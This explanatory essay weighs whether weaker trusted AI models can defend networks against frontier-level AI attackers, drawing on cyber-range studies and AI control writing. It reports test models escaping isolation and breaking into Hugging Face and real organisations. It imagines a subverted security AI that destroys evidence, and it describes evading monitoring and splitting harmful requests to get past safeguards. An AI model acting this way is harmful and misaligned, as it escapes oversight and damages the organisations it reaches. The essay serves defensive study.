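# Weaker trusted AI models in cyber defence against frontier-level attackers

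## Trusted and untrusted models in cyber defence

Cyber defence protects computer systems against people and programs that try to break into them, steal from them or shut them down. Defenders have long used ordinary software that scans for flaws, recognises malicious files and raises alarms about unusual traffic. They now also use AI models, as attackers do. On both sides these are mainly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and can read and write both.

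Nobody can fully predict what the strongest models will do, and one of them may itself be the intruder. Older tools did not raise this problem. A defender can instead use a weaker model that is easier to vouch for, or no model at all, but these weaker tools may not hold against an attacker with the best ones. Official advice is mixed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that keeping pace with frontier AI "will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience" over the coming decade. New Zealand's NCSC tells network defenders in *Frontier AI* (2026) that effective security controls remain the best line of defence.

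A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. Frontier models are usually hosted, meaning that developers run them on their own computers and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Open-weight models tend to be less capable than frontier models. The capability lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of a weaker model that matches it on a given test.

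### The defender's jobs

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways in which AI may change the contest between attackers and defenders, and concludes that the field is too varied to say in general which side gains. The same caution applies to comparing weak and strong models, because a model may be good enough for one defensive task and hopeless at another.

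Cyber defence starts before any attack, with finding flaws in software. A flaw matters when an attacker can turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack. The most dangerous flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to those who could fix them. The classical way to find flaws is static analysis, which checks code against fixed rules without running it. A rule might flag every place where a program copies data without checking that the data fits. Other tools run the program and send it unexpected inputs. All these tools are fast and predictable, but they miss errors that depend on what the program is supposed to do. *The Symmetry Problem* (Steven van der Baan, 2026) describes a web scanner that requests another user's record. The server returns it with the normal success code, and the scanner marks the page as clean because its rules don't cover who should see the record.

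A language model can read the code and compare what it does with what it seems meant to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two results. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps), found a critical memory flaw in a widely used database engine. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. Competitors could also give their systems conventional security tools, so the score can't be credited to the models alone. Van der Baan notes that Big Sleep's confirmed finds in 2024 were all memory errors, so it is less clear whether models do much better than scanners on errors of meaning.

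Sensitivity is the share of real flaws that a flaw-finding tool flags, and specificity is the share of sound code that it leaves alone. Specificity matters more than one might expect because flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 9 of the 10 flaws, but also 5% of the 9,990 sound functions, which is about 500, so fewer than one report in fifty is real. Someone then has to triage the reports, sorting real from false and urgent from minor, and models can help with this too.

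Developers then write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, check that it breaks nothing else and send it out. Ordinary management software tracks which machines still run the old version. AI models can draft and review patches, but people may be the bottleneck. *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK government's account of a pilot of frontier models in its departments, describes this use as promising but warns against overwhelming the human processes around the patches. Time is also short. Van der Baan cites an estimate from CERT-EU, the security team of the EU's institutions, that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw is about minus seven days, which means attacks often start before there is a patch to install.

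No defender fixes every flaw, so someone also has to watch for intruders. Much of this detection relies on signatures, which are stored patterns that let a tool recognise known malicious code or activity. Signatures take little computing power to use but fail against anything sufficiently new. Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alert when something departs from it, but many of their alerts are false alarms. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes AI that sifts through those alerts and separates threats from noise. This AI can only work with what the organisation records. A commenter on the essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* points out that many organisations do not monitor DNS traffic (the lookups that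 turn web names into network addresses) because the volume is too great. An intruder who knows that one command program is being watched can also use another.

Once an alert looks real, investigators work out how the intruder got in, which accounts they used and what they took. They search logs, take apart any malicious program and build a timeline, which can take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, reconstructed a July 2026 attack in hours by having AI agents read more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

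Responding to an intrusion means cancelling stolen passwords and keys, isolating machines and rebuilding them from clean copies. Scripts and written playbooks cover the routine steps. Megas and colleagues list automatic lockdown as a use of AI, but warn that AI makes mistakes, gives confident wrong answers and can be manipulated by attackers. A bad model can probably do the most harm in response, because the access it needs to lock out an intruder also lets it lock out staff. Another commenter on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* imagines subverted security AIs that destroy evidence, forge new evidence and get the employee who noticed fired. An automatic responder would have some of the powers that scenario requires.

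### Why trust and capability pull apart

A model is trusted if its user has good reason to believe that it will not deliberately work against them, and untrusted otherwise. An untrusted model may still be harmless. The distinction comes from AI safety research, where people plan for the possibility that a developer's own best model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Trust here concerns only intent, so a trusted model can still overlook flaws, and an attacker can still trick it. A static analyser also has bugs, but its intent is hardly in question because it has no aims.

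Good behaviour in tests does not show whether a model is harmless or behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested. Redwood Research's *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* therefore proposes testing whether the model is able to deceive its overseers. Researchers quiz the model on how to do so and on its own circumstances, such as what share of the code it writes is read by a human before it runs. They train it on similar questions to give it every chance to do well. If it still fails, it is very unlikely to manage the deception in practice, whatever its aims.

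A method like this certifies only weak models. As a model gets better at strategic reasoning, there is less reason to trust it, even if its aims are excellent. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* acknowledges, in a reply to a reader, that a model can be well aligned and still untrusted. This is a particular problem for defenders, because the reasoning that makes a model good at tracing an intruder's plan overlaps with the reasoning it would need to carry out a plan of its own. The essay concedes that the distinction between trusted and untrusted models would no longer apply if researchers found another reliable way to rule out deception. Experiments are also needed to establish whether weakness is a good reason to trust a model.

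An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its data in-house, and no provider can refuse its requests. But having the weights is not enough to know what the model will do. Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering during development that plants hidden triggers in a model, though they note that nobody has yet established how feasible this is in practice.

### Two gaps

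People often confuse two capability gaps. The first is between the defender's trusted model and frontier models, and it is the capability the defender gives up by using only trusted models. The second is between the defender's best tools, trusted or not, and whatever the attacker has.

The gap between trusted models and the frontier can change independently of the gap between defenders and attackers. A bank that relies on a two-year-old trusted model is well behind the frontier, yet level with a criminal who runs the same model at home. Hugging Face's investigators, by contrast, could buy stronger models, but those models refused to do the work. Selling frontier models to defenders on better terms narrows the gap with attackers but does not change the gap between trusted models and the frontier. It can also make defenders dependent on those models. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence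 think tank, predicts that access to these tools will become necessary for an adequate defence, and raises the question of how Britain can use them without depending on them.

Neither gap leads directly to more break-ins. Defenders have the source code and logs of their own systems and the right to change those systems. Bengio and colleagues report that models' results on tests with source code do not reliably predict their results against targets whose code the attacker cannot see, so the same model may well be more useful to the defender than to the attacker. However, a hospital or a power company needs tools of proven reliability, and there is no standard way to prove that an AI tool is reliable, while attackers can use any tool that works often enough.

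The capability gap between two models also depends on the test. A weak model might match last year's frontier models at spotting flaws in short pieces of code but remain far behind them on a cyber range, a simulated network in which researchers practise and measure whole attacks.

### Three kinds of attacker

Some attackers use a hosted frontier model. This gives them the strongest tool on sale, but the company hosting it can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts. Security researchers have found experimental malware that calls a hosted AI service while it runs, and this dependence makes the malware easy to disrupt. These controls do not stop every attack. Bengio and colleagues recount a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used the developer's models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions.

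Some attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them or refuse their requests. They can also bypass the model's safeguards. But open-weight models lag behind frontier models in capability, which limits these attackers, and a defender with access to a frontier model can expect to have the better model.

The remaining attacker is a misaligned frontier system acting on its own. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there were no reports of fully autonomous attacks in the real world. In July, according to OpenAI, models that it was testing internally escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test, which the company had not intended. Before Hugging Face knew this, it had named two possible sources of the attack, both incorrect: a hosted model that someone had tricked past its restrictions, or an unrestricted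 open-weight model.

This last attacker is the hardest to defend against. It may be a model that its developer has never released, so that outside defenders cannot buy one as strong. Account bans do not stop it. The strongest model a defender can get may also be the same model as the attacker, or one from the same developer with much the same training. If training produced the misaligned goal, every copy is likely to have it, and a defender who asks such a model to investigate may be giving the logs to a second system with that goal. Hugging Face did not know which model was attacking it when it chose one for its own analysis, so it could not have known which to avoid.

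A copy of the attacking model has drawbacks as a defender even if it can be trusted. Van der Baan argues that attacking and defending AI tools miss the same flaws because they learn from the same published records of past ones. He cites a benchmark in which AI testers succeeded about 87% of the time on documented flaws and about 13% under realistic, unfamiliar conditions. His employer, NCC Group, sells testing by human experts, so it has an interest in this argument. Shared blind spots matter less if the attacking model is the only attacker, because it can't exploit a flaw that neither model can find. The greater worry is that the attacking model can estimate what its copy would flag as suspicious and avoid it. A weaker model of different origin might be harder to predict, though it would also miss more.

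### Three views

There are three views on what defenders should do. The first is that weaker trusted models, classical tools and well-run ordinary security can hold off a frontier-level attacker, because the defender controls the environment in which the attack takes place. The second is that only frontier models can keep up with frontier models. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* makes this claim about AI that threatens humanity's survival, arguing that the defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. The third view, between these two, is that frontier models should do the demanding work, while weaker trusted models, classical tools and human staff check the results before anyone acts on them.

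## The case for relying on weaker trusted tools

On this view, a weak model can defend a network against a stronger one because the defender built the network and can rebuild it, seldom needs the skills at which frontier models are furthest ahead, and gets many chances to notice an intruder. Cheap AI labour also makes it practical to enforce security rules that used to be too tedious.

### Defenders own the ground

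Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argues in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* that even an ideal attacker could not break into a system designed and run by an ideal defender, because it would have no flaws. Real defenders fall far short of that ideal, but they have the source code, configuration files and internal monitoring data, which an outsider has to steal or guess. They can also change the network, for instance by dividing it into zones with guarded gateways, so that an intruder who takes over one machine can't easily reach the others.

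*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested how much the network affects the outcome of an attack. The attacker in all twenty runs on cyber ranges was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier-class model. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, which has about 30 billion parameters and is small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines. The attacker won all ten runs on a range that imitated a company network, which was easy to move around in and still had factory passwords on some of its security tools. The other range imitated a military network split into guarded zones. It held in all ten runs, whichever model defended it, although in one run the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended.

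This result is better evidence for the strength of the network than for the skill of the small model. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier attack on the same military network with no defender, in which Opus 4.6 needed about 48 hours over five sessions to conquer it. In one four-hour session, it took only three machines. The attackers in the twenty-run study had about five and a half hours each, so the network would probably have held up fairly well with nobody defending it. An attacker with more time, or a stronger model, might have got through. People who favour weaker tools can accept all of this, since a well-built network is itself a classical tool and raises no question of trust.

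On the company network, Balassone and colleagues found that the weaker model, alias2-mini, lost an average of 9.8 machines per run, compared with 4.6 for Opus 4.6. In the earlier study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, alias2-mini had a map of this network, the administrators' passwords, the logs and a thirty-minute head start, but still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took 6 machines and needed twelve hours instead of four. Alias2-mini noticed the attacker sooner, after about 20 minutes rather than two hours, but it never changed the network's passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that "information asymmetry alone is insufficient" where defence takes judgement. They wrote the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for alias2-mini, which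 put it at a disadvantage. However, the lead researchers on both studies work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

The small model's worst mistake was neglecting a routine step, changing the factory passwords on the security tools before the attack. According to Balassone and colleagues, this was the most effective defensive act in all twenty runs. A script can do it, so a sensible version of this view would leave such steps to scripts and checklists and use the small model for the rest.

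The main objection is that many owners don't know their own networks. Dark Reading's *The Detection Trap* argues that intruders often understand a network better than the people defending it. According to Newman, this can happen when staff forget that a system exists, or when its manufacturer goes out of business and the updates stop. In 2017 anyone on the internet could open a sensitive application at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, by typing "admin" as both the username and password. The US cybersecurity agency CISA often needs a subpoena to find out who owns a vulnerable system.

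Arguably, these owners have an advantage they aren't using. Ordinary software can routinely list machines, patch them and switch off the forgotten ones. But this only helps if they do it before an attacker arrives, and an AI attacker can map a neglected network in hours.

### Defence rarely needs a working exploit

To build an exploit, an attacker often has to chain several flaws together in exactly the right way, with little feedback when something goes wrong. A defender who sees that a program is missing a check can add it without knowing whether anyone could have exploited the gap. A model that is too weak to build exploits might therefore still be good enough for defence.

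The model alias2-mini failed as an attacker but defended successfully when it had full control of every machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first had it attack eight practice networks, where it captured none of 164 flags, tokens planted on machines to prove that an attacker has reached them. Opus 4.6 captured 67. They then had each model defend two of these networks against Opus 4.6. Without a defender, the attacker had taken all 6 flags on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. It took none when either model defended with full control. The defenders restricted remote logins, tightened firewalls and removed unnecessary privileges, none of which required an exploit. alias2-mini finished this work in three to five minutes.

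On the larger network, both models won by setting the firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which left every server unreachable. A company that did the same would keep out intruders, but its customers could not reach it either. The score counted only captured flags, so it did not penalise the outage.

A more general objection is that defenders can use exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. A typical flaw took about two weeks to patch, and developers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws when Anthropic counted. When defenders have far more flaws than they can fix, a working exploit is the best evidence that a flaw deserves attention. The models that can produce such exploits are specialised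 and strong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about 95% of a set of advanced offensive tasks, while standard models completed 2% at most.

Fixing a flaw often takes less work than proving that it is dangerous. A defender can close an unused port or change a password without ranking the problem against others. According to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, the security company AISLE goes further and argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model. When a fix is difficult or risky, though, the defender needs to know whether the flaw is exploitable, and a weak model may not be able to tell.

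This premise is less useful than it looks, because attackers can often do without exploits too. When Opus 4.6 took over the undefended company network, it exploited no software flaws. It got from the outer firewall to the central account system with default passwords, reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools. The difficulty of writing exploits doesn't help the defender against an attack like that, so the defender has to rely on basic security upkeep and on noticing that something is wrong.

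### Every step can give an intruder away

Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in intrusion detection, argued in TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) that once an intruder is inside, the defender needs to spot only one sign of their presence to start a response, and the signs multiply as the intruder spreads. He was answering the common view that defenders must protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts this among the attackers' structural advantages. But an intruder still has plenty to do after getting in, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests for AI attackers, lists exploring the network, gaining higher privileges, using stolen credentials and moving from machine to machine.

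A calculation shows how much this could help. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated intrusion of 32 steps, which Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can both complete. Suppose that the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing each step, and that the steps are independent, so that missing one step makes it no more likely that the defender will miss the next. The intruder stays hidden only if the defender misses all 32. The chance of catching the intruder is therefore

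1 − (1 − *p*)^32.

If a weak tool has a 5% chance (*p*) of detecting each step of an intrusion, the chance that it misses all 32 steps is 0.95^32, or about 19%. The argument for weak tools is appealing because even such a poor detector would catch about 81% of intrusions.

If *p* is 1%, however, the defender catches only about 27% of intrusions, and if it is 0.1%, about 3%. At 1% per step, an intrusion would have to take more than 160 steps for the defender's chance of catching it to return to 81%. The defender's chances therefore depend heavily on the attacker's skill at hiding, which may well improve with general capability.

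Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect that it will. They predict that AI attackers will vary their methods so that no pattern recurs, keep their activity below the level that sets off alarms, and use the same tools as the organisation's own AI agents. In an early sign of this, Google documented malware in 2025 that used a language model to rewrite its code every hour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also point out that the networks in the 32-step simulation were small and weakly defended, so completing it doesn't show that these models can evade a competent security team.

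None of the attackers in the study by Balassone and colleagues disguised their traffic or erased their traces, and most gave themselves away by scanning the network or guessing passwords. Even so, the defender never noticed the attacker in three of the ten runs on the company network, two with alias2-mini defending and one with Opus 4.6. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which a model had reached the internet and compromised a real organisation. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they don't suggest that ordinary detection is reliable.

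The assumption of independence matters as much as the value of *p*. Suppose half of all intruders have found a blind spot that hides them throughout, while the defender has a 10% chance of noticing each step the others take. The average chance per step is still 5%, but the defender now catches 97% of the visible intruders and none of the rest, which is about 48% overall instead of 81%. In the worst case, the defender notices either every step of an intrusion or none, so 32 steps give no better chance of detection than one.

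An intruder can create such a blind spot. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the program the defender used to inspect and manage its machines. They then sent their commands through it, so the commands looked like ordinary administration in the network monitoring. One attacker gained control of the whole network this way in 84 minutes without the defender noticing.

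Defenders can restore some independence by storing copies of the logs where an intruder can't alter them, using several unrelated kinds of sensor, and planting decoy systems that no honest user has a reason to touch. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend decoys designed to attract AI attackers as one of several layers of detection. Setting up these measures takes effort but doesn't obviously require a frontier model.

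Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what happens when the attackers are numerous and learn from their failures. In his model the attacker faces *n* defences, and each attempt on a defence succeeds with probability *q*. Once broken, a defence stays broken. The attacker then needs about *n*(1 − *q*)/*q* attempts in total, and each attempt carries a chance *d* of discovery. The probability of getting through unseen is

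(1 − *d*)^(*n*(1 − *q*)/*q*).

If an attacker must get through 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts, and each attempt carries a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers succeeds is less than 5%. If the defender doubles the number of defences, the attempts each one takes or the detection rate, that chance falls to about one in a hundred million.

Lohn presents this as good news for defenders, and it does show that many mediocre defences can add up to a strong one. But a lower detection rate weakens the defence just as sharply. If the attackers halve the rate to 2.5%, about 70 of the 100,000 get through. Lohn also assumes that the attempts are independent and that a defender who finds an intruder repairs everything the intruder broke.

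Detecting an intruder is of little use if the response comes too late. In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich accepted that short intrusions and small thefts are harder to detect, but thought both were good for the defender because the intruder achieves less. This is less reassuring when an AI can take over a network in 84 minutes. The fastest detection in the twenty runs, with alias2-mini defending, came after eight minutes, and the attacker still took over every machine. Lohn finds that the outcome depends heavily on the relative speed of attack and defence. He notes that defenders can slow activity on their own network, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting file transfers and locking accounts after failed logins. For those who would rely on weaker trusted tools, these classical controls are probably the best answer to a fast attacker.

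### Modest AI makes strict policies affordable

Many good security policies exist mainly on paper because they take too much human work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in June 2024, in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, that AI could do this work. His essay is mainly about insiders at AI companies, though he notes that most outside attackers begin by gaining the ability to impersonate an insider. He proposes four techniques:

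- **Monitoring.** An AI reads every command that an employee types, along with its context, before the command runs. It blocks the very suspicious ones and alerts a colleague, and it marks the mildly suspicious ones for later review. Some companies already require a second person to approve sensitive actions, but no company could afford to do that for every command.
- **Trust displacement.** Employees give up their direct access to sensitive systems and ask an AI in plain English to do the task. A malicious employee can hide a trap in a carefully written command, but it is harder to hide one in an English request that the AI then carries out in its own way.
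- **Fine-grained permissions.** Each program and person gets access only to what the job requires. Tools for this exist, such as SELinux, but few people outside the military use it because it is so annoying to configure. An AI could write a hundred lines of permissions for a script, run it, see what it had missed and try again.
- **Investigation.** Software already flags suspicious events, but staff have time to look into only some of them. An AI could look into many more.

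Shlegeris assumes throughout that the models doing this work are trusted. Companies that doubt this would need further precautions, mostly sting operations that tempt a model to misbehave. He says trusted models could use the same techniques to watch untrusted ones, because almost everything the essay says about humans also applies to untrusted models. He is "very unsure" whether the techniques would radically reduce security risk overall.

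The essay is about powerful AI, so it doesn't show that weak models are enough. Shlegeris asks whether the methods would work if the models of 2024 were the most trusted ones we ever had, but leaves the question to future research. One reader thought those models were nowhere near good enough, because people could fool them and they would "break things all the time" even when nobody was trying to fool them. Another thought GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for spotting suspicious actions.

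A weak model can probably handle some of these techniques better than others. Permissions look easiest, because a script that lacks a permission fails visibly and the model can correct it. Permissions that are too generous cause no error, so someone still has to check for those. A model that investigates attacks only needs to read, so its mistakes waste time but break nothing. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model that pieced together real attacks from a computer's logs, but also flagged a standard Windows process as malicious because it had made encrypted connections to several outside addresses. The open-weight model that Hugging Face's staff used in July 2026 did similar work. Trust displacement is the most demanding, because the AI holds the access that the employees gave up. One of Shlegeris's readers guessed that the techniques would become feasible in a similar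 order, starting with permissions, then monitoring, then trust displacement.

Evidence supports the worry that a weaker model will break things. In the cyber ranges, alias2-mini locked itself out more than once while tightening security. But using a stronger model only partly solves the problem. In one run, Opus 4.6 itself caused five incidents by hardening systems too aggressively. In another, its security script left a readable password on a machine, and the attacker found and used it.

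Attackers can also trick a model that has no bad intentions. One reader objected that a monitoring AI could do its job perfectly until an insider sent it the right message, and that the insider would then have the AI's privileges. Shlegeris replies that an insider can't practise against the real system, because the first failed attempt may get them caught and fired. He adds that the company can keep the attacker's words away from the model, for instance by letting it investigate records of network connections without reading any text that the suspicious program wrote.

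The second reply works against any attacker, but the first is weaker against outsiders, who lose little when one attempt fails. The first reply is weaker still if the defender uses an open-weight model, because the attacker can download the same model and rehearse against it in private. A defender could make rehearsal harder by keeping secret which model it uses and the instructions it gives the model.

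Some of the difficulty does not depend on the model's capability. A reader with experience of managing permissions wrote that the hard part is working out how people could do their jobs with less access, and then persuading them to change. Staff resist extra steps, especially at AI companies that are moving as fast as they can and whose employees can easily leave for a competitor. The same reader thought staff might be easier to persuade if asking the AI were quicker than doing the task by hand.

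## The case that defenders need frontier models

People who think defenders need frontier models point to what weaker tools miss. If a frontier model can find a flaw or hide an intrusion that the defender's model can't detect, an attacker with the frontier model will probably exploit that gap sooner or later. Careful upkeep of the network would only postpone the break-in.

### The symmetry thesis

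*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* states this view in its most general form. To protect humanity indefinitely from misaligned AI, the defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. Given the same resources as the attacker, it would have to be able to do all the same damage. The author concludes that "we cannot build weak AI to defend against strong AI", but says the thesis is not well argued for and may be too strong.

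The essay offers two analogies. Terrorists and the security services that fight them both need to shoot, and both look for weak points, though the services do so to guard them. Hackers and security professionals both need to understand computer systems, and people can move between the two jobs.

Both analogies cover only part of defence. Security services also use locked doors and metal detectors, which help guards stop attackers who are better shots than they are. In computing, a penetration tester needs a hacker's skills, but an administrator can install patches or divide a network into zones without them. On the smaller practice network, alias2-mini held off Opus 4.6 despite having failed as an attacker.

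The reasons behind the analogies are harder to dismiss. Attackers and defenders need the same understanding of how programs and networks behave. Both also have to search for flaws, at least where a single successful attack would do so much damage that the defender can't wait for attackers to find them first. And even when one side has a large overall advantage, the two can meet on equal terms in individual fights. An army is much larger than a guerrilla force, but in a skirmish both sides need people who can shoot. Similarly, both sides on the cyber ranges fought to control the same machines through the same tool, Velociraptor.

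However, the essay weakens its conclusion by conceding that the defender may need a higher or lower level of each capability than the attacker. A weaker model can also read code, look for flaws and plan an attack, though less well. If a lower level can be enough, the thesis does not rule out defending against strong AI with weak AI. Ruling it out would require showing how much of each capability defence needs.

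The thesis also concerns threats to humanity's survival, where there is no recovering from a single failure. Most companies can recover from a break-in and fix the weakness the intruder used, so the argument fits a power grid, or the computers where a developer keeps its strongest models, better than an ordinary office network.

The paper also gives a reason why the thesis might be false. An attacker needs to find only one exploitable flaw, so the defender has to ensure that there are none. This sounds much harder, but the defender can rule out a whole category of flaws at once without understanding each one. Formal verification, for example, uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified, and it takes very different skills from hacking.

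Supporters of the thesis can reply that a proof covers only what the specification mentions. An attacker can still get into a verified program by guessing that its password is "admin". Most software in use has no such proof, and writing one is so hard that it may require a frontier model.

### One gap is enough

Caleb Withers of CNAS notes in *Tipping the Scales* that modern software has too many flaws for anyone to find and fix them all. Defenders can only hope that the ones they miss are too difficult for attackers to find and exploit. Whether they are depends on the attacker's model, so a search that was thorough enough last year may be inadequate against this year's models, even if the software hasn't changed.

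Suppose a system has *N* exploitable flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, and the attacker then finds each one with probability *a*. If all these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker finds at least one flaw that is still open is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*.

If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each, the attacker has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 50 of the flaws only reduces this to 92%, while fixing 90 reduces it to 40% and fixing 99 reduces it to 5%. Each fix lowers the risk by more than the one before, and the last few flaws are presumably the ones that weaker models miss. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends using frontier models to look for flaws wherever possible.

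The chances may not be independent, though. Withers asks whether weaker AI systems sometimes find flaws that stronger ones miss, as happens among human researchers. If stronger models find everything that weaker ones find, a defender who has the attacker's model and searches first can fix every flaw the attacker would have found, while a defender with a weaker model leaves the flaws that only the stronger model can find. This would be roughly true if, as some people argue, a model's intelligence limits what it can find however long it runs. But if models vary a lot in which flaws they find, even a defender with an equal model will miss some, and a weaker model of different origin might find some of those.

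Finding a flaw is also only the first step of a break-in, so the calculation overstates the danger for a network with several layers of defence. The calculation is most worrying where a single flaw gives the attacker full access.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied a small group of large US technology firms that received a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, before others through Project Glasswing. It compared the flaws they disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Relative to the firms without access, those with access more than doubled their disclosures and disclosed about 150% more high-impact flaws. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

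That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited falls by more than half. It was reasonable to fear that attackers would take advantage of the extra disclosures, and the study shows that they didn't. It doesn't show that attacks became rarer, although some of the fixes may prevent later attacks. It also doesn't compare Mythos with a cheaper model searching the same code.

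The firms in the study write software that many other organisations use. A hospital that installs the firms' patches benefits from Mythos without running it. Even if somebody has to search the code with a frontier model, that doesn't mean every defender needs one.

### Attackers can afford mistakes

AI models make things up and give different answers to the same question. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* argues that these flaws do little to hinder attackers. An attacker can ask for twenty versions of a fraudulent message, throw away nineteen and send the best. In early 2024, criminals stole $25 million from the engineering company Arup with a fake video call that only had to be convincing long enough for someone to authorise a transfer.

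An attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs $2 in computing and a success brings in $10,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 5,000. A defender can't accept such a low success rate. An AI that handles 1,000 alerts a day and responds wrongly to 1% of them will disrupt legitimate work ten times a day. The essay adds that people more readily forgive an analyst who isolates the wrong machine than an AI agent that does the same, and that they tend to take the agent out of service.

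Withers also expects attackers to get faster at working out which flaw a new patch fixes and attacking machines that haven't installed it. Defenders will then be under pressure to install patches automatically, without time to test them carefully. A faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024.

A more capable model isn't always more reliable, so defenders don't necessarily need better models than attackers do. Withers points out that frontier models can solve very hard coding problems and still fail at basic logic puzzles. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* concludes that "the contest is not who has the smarter model" and looks for reliability in the system around the model instead. The model can suggest anything, but fixed rules limit what it can do, and staff can undo its actions.

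Limiting what a model may do works well against the danger of wrong actions. It does less about missed attacks, because limits won't help the model notice an intruder. Defenders still have reason to want a stronger model to detect intruders.

Many experts expect attackers to benefit from AI first. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, 57% of respondents said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, according to Cybersecurity Dive. More than 80% also said AI would very likely improve every defensive task the survey asked about, from finding flaws to responding to incidents. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also predicts an early advantage for attackers, with defenders able to catch up later.

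These forecasts are only weak evidence that defenders need frontier models, because buying a stronger model would not directly fix any of what respondents saw as the biggest gaps in defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* lists these gaps as slow responses, legal frameworks and coordination.

### Training AI to attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that defenders have to build AI attackers. The attacker it considers is a criminal who wants money and has the best AI agents available, but none of a state's resources. Until recently, developing an exploit took so much skilled work that it was profitable only against rich victims or widely used software. AI agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure and badly maintained systems too. Once inside, an agent can read a victim's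 documents and work out what would be most profitable to steal or threaten.

A defender can't learn from flaw-detection tools which flaws a frontier-level attacker will use, or how the attacker might combine them. The defender can find out by having an AI agent attack a copy of the system. Companies already hire people to do this, but human testers can't cover thousands of obscure systems.

Zhuo and colleagues don't expect developers' safeguards to solve the problem. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model to stop it refusing. With a hosted model, the attacker can divide a harmful job into steps that each look harmless. The researchers therefore make three proposals:

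- **Better tests.** These should cover a whole attack, including parts that tests in early 2026 left out, such as chaining exploits together and controlling machines after taking them over.
- **Trained attackers.** Most attacking agents followed workflows written by people. Developers could instead train agents by trial and error on cyber ranges, where an exploit either works or fails.
- **Containment.** The attacking agents would stay on isolated, closely monitored ranges. Developers would turn their discoveries into patches, tests and separate defensive agents that only detect, diagnose and repair.

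Zhuo and colleagues argue that these tools' frequent failures may not deter criminals, because early phishing kits, which help criminals set up fake websites and messages, were also unreliable and still made them money. The arithmetic supports this argument, since a criminal who spends little on each attempt can profit even if most attempts fail.

Containment is a more serious problem. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test before they broke into Hugging Face. A programme that trains many models to attack would create more chances for such accidents. Zhuo and colleagues accept that keeping these abilities in responsible hands is a significant challenge, and would rely on both access controls and the models' own training.

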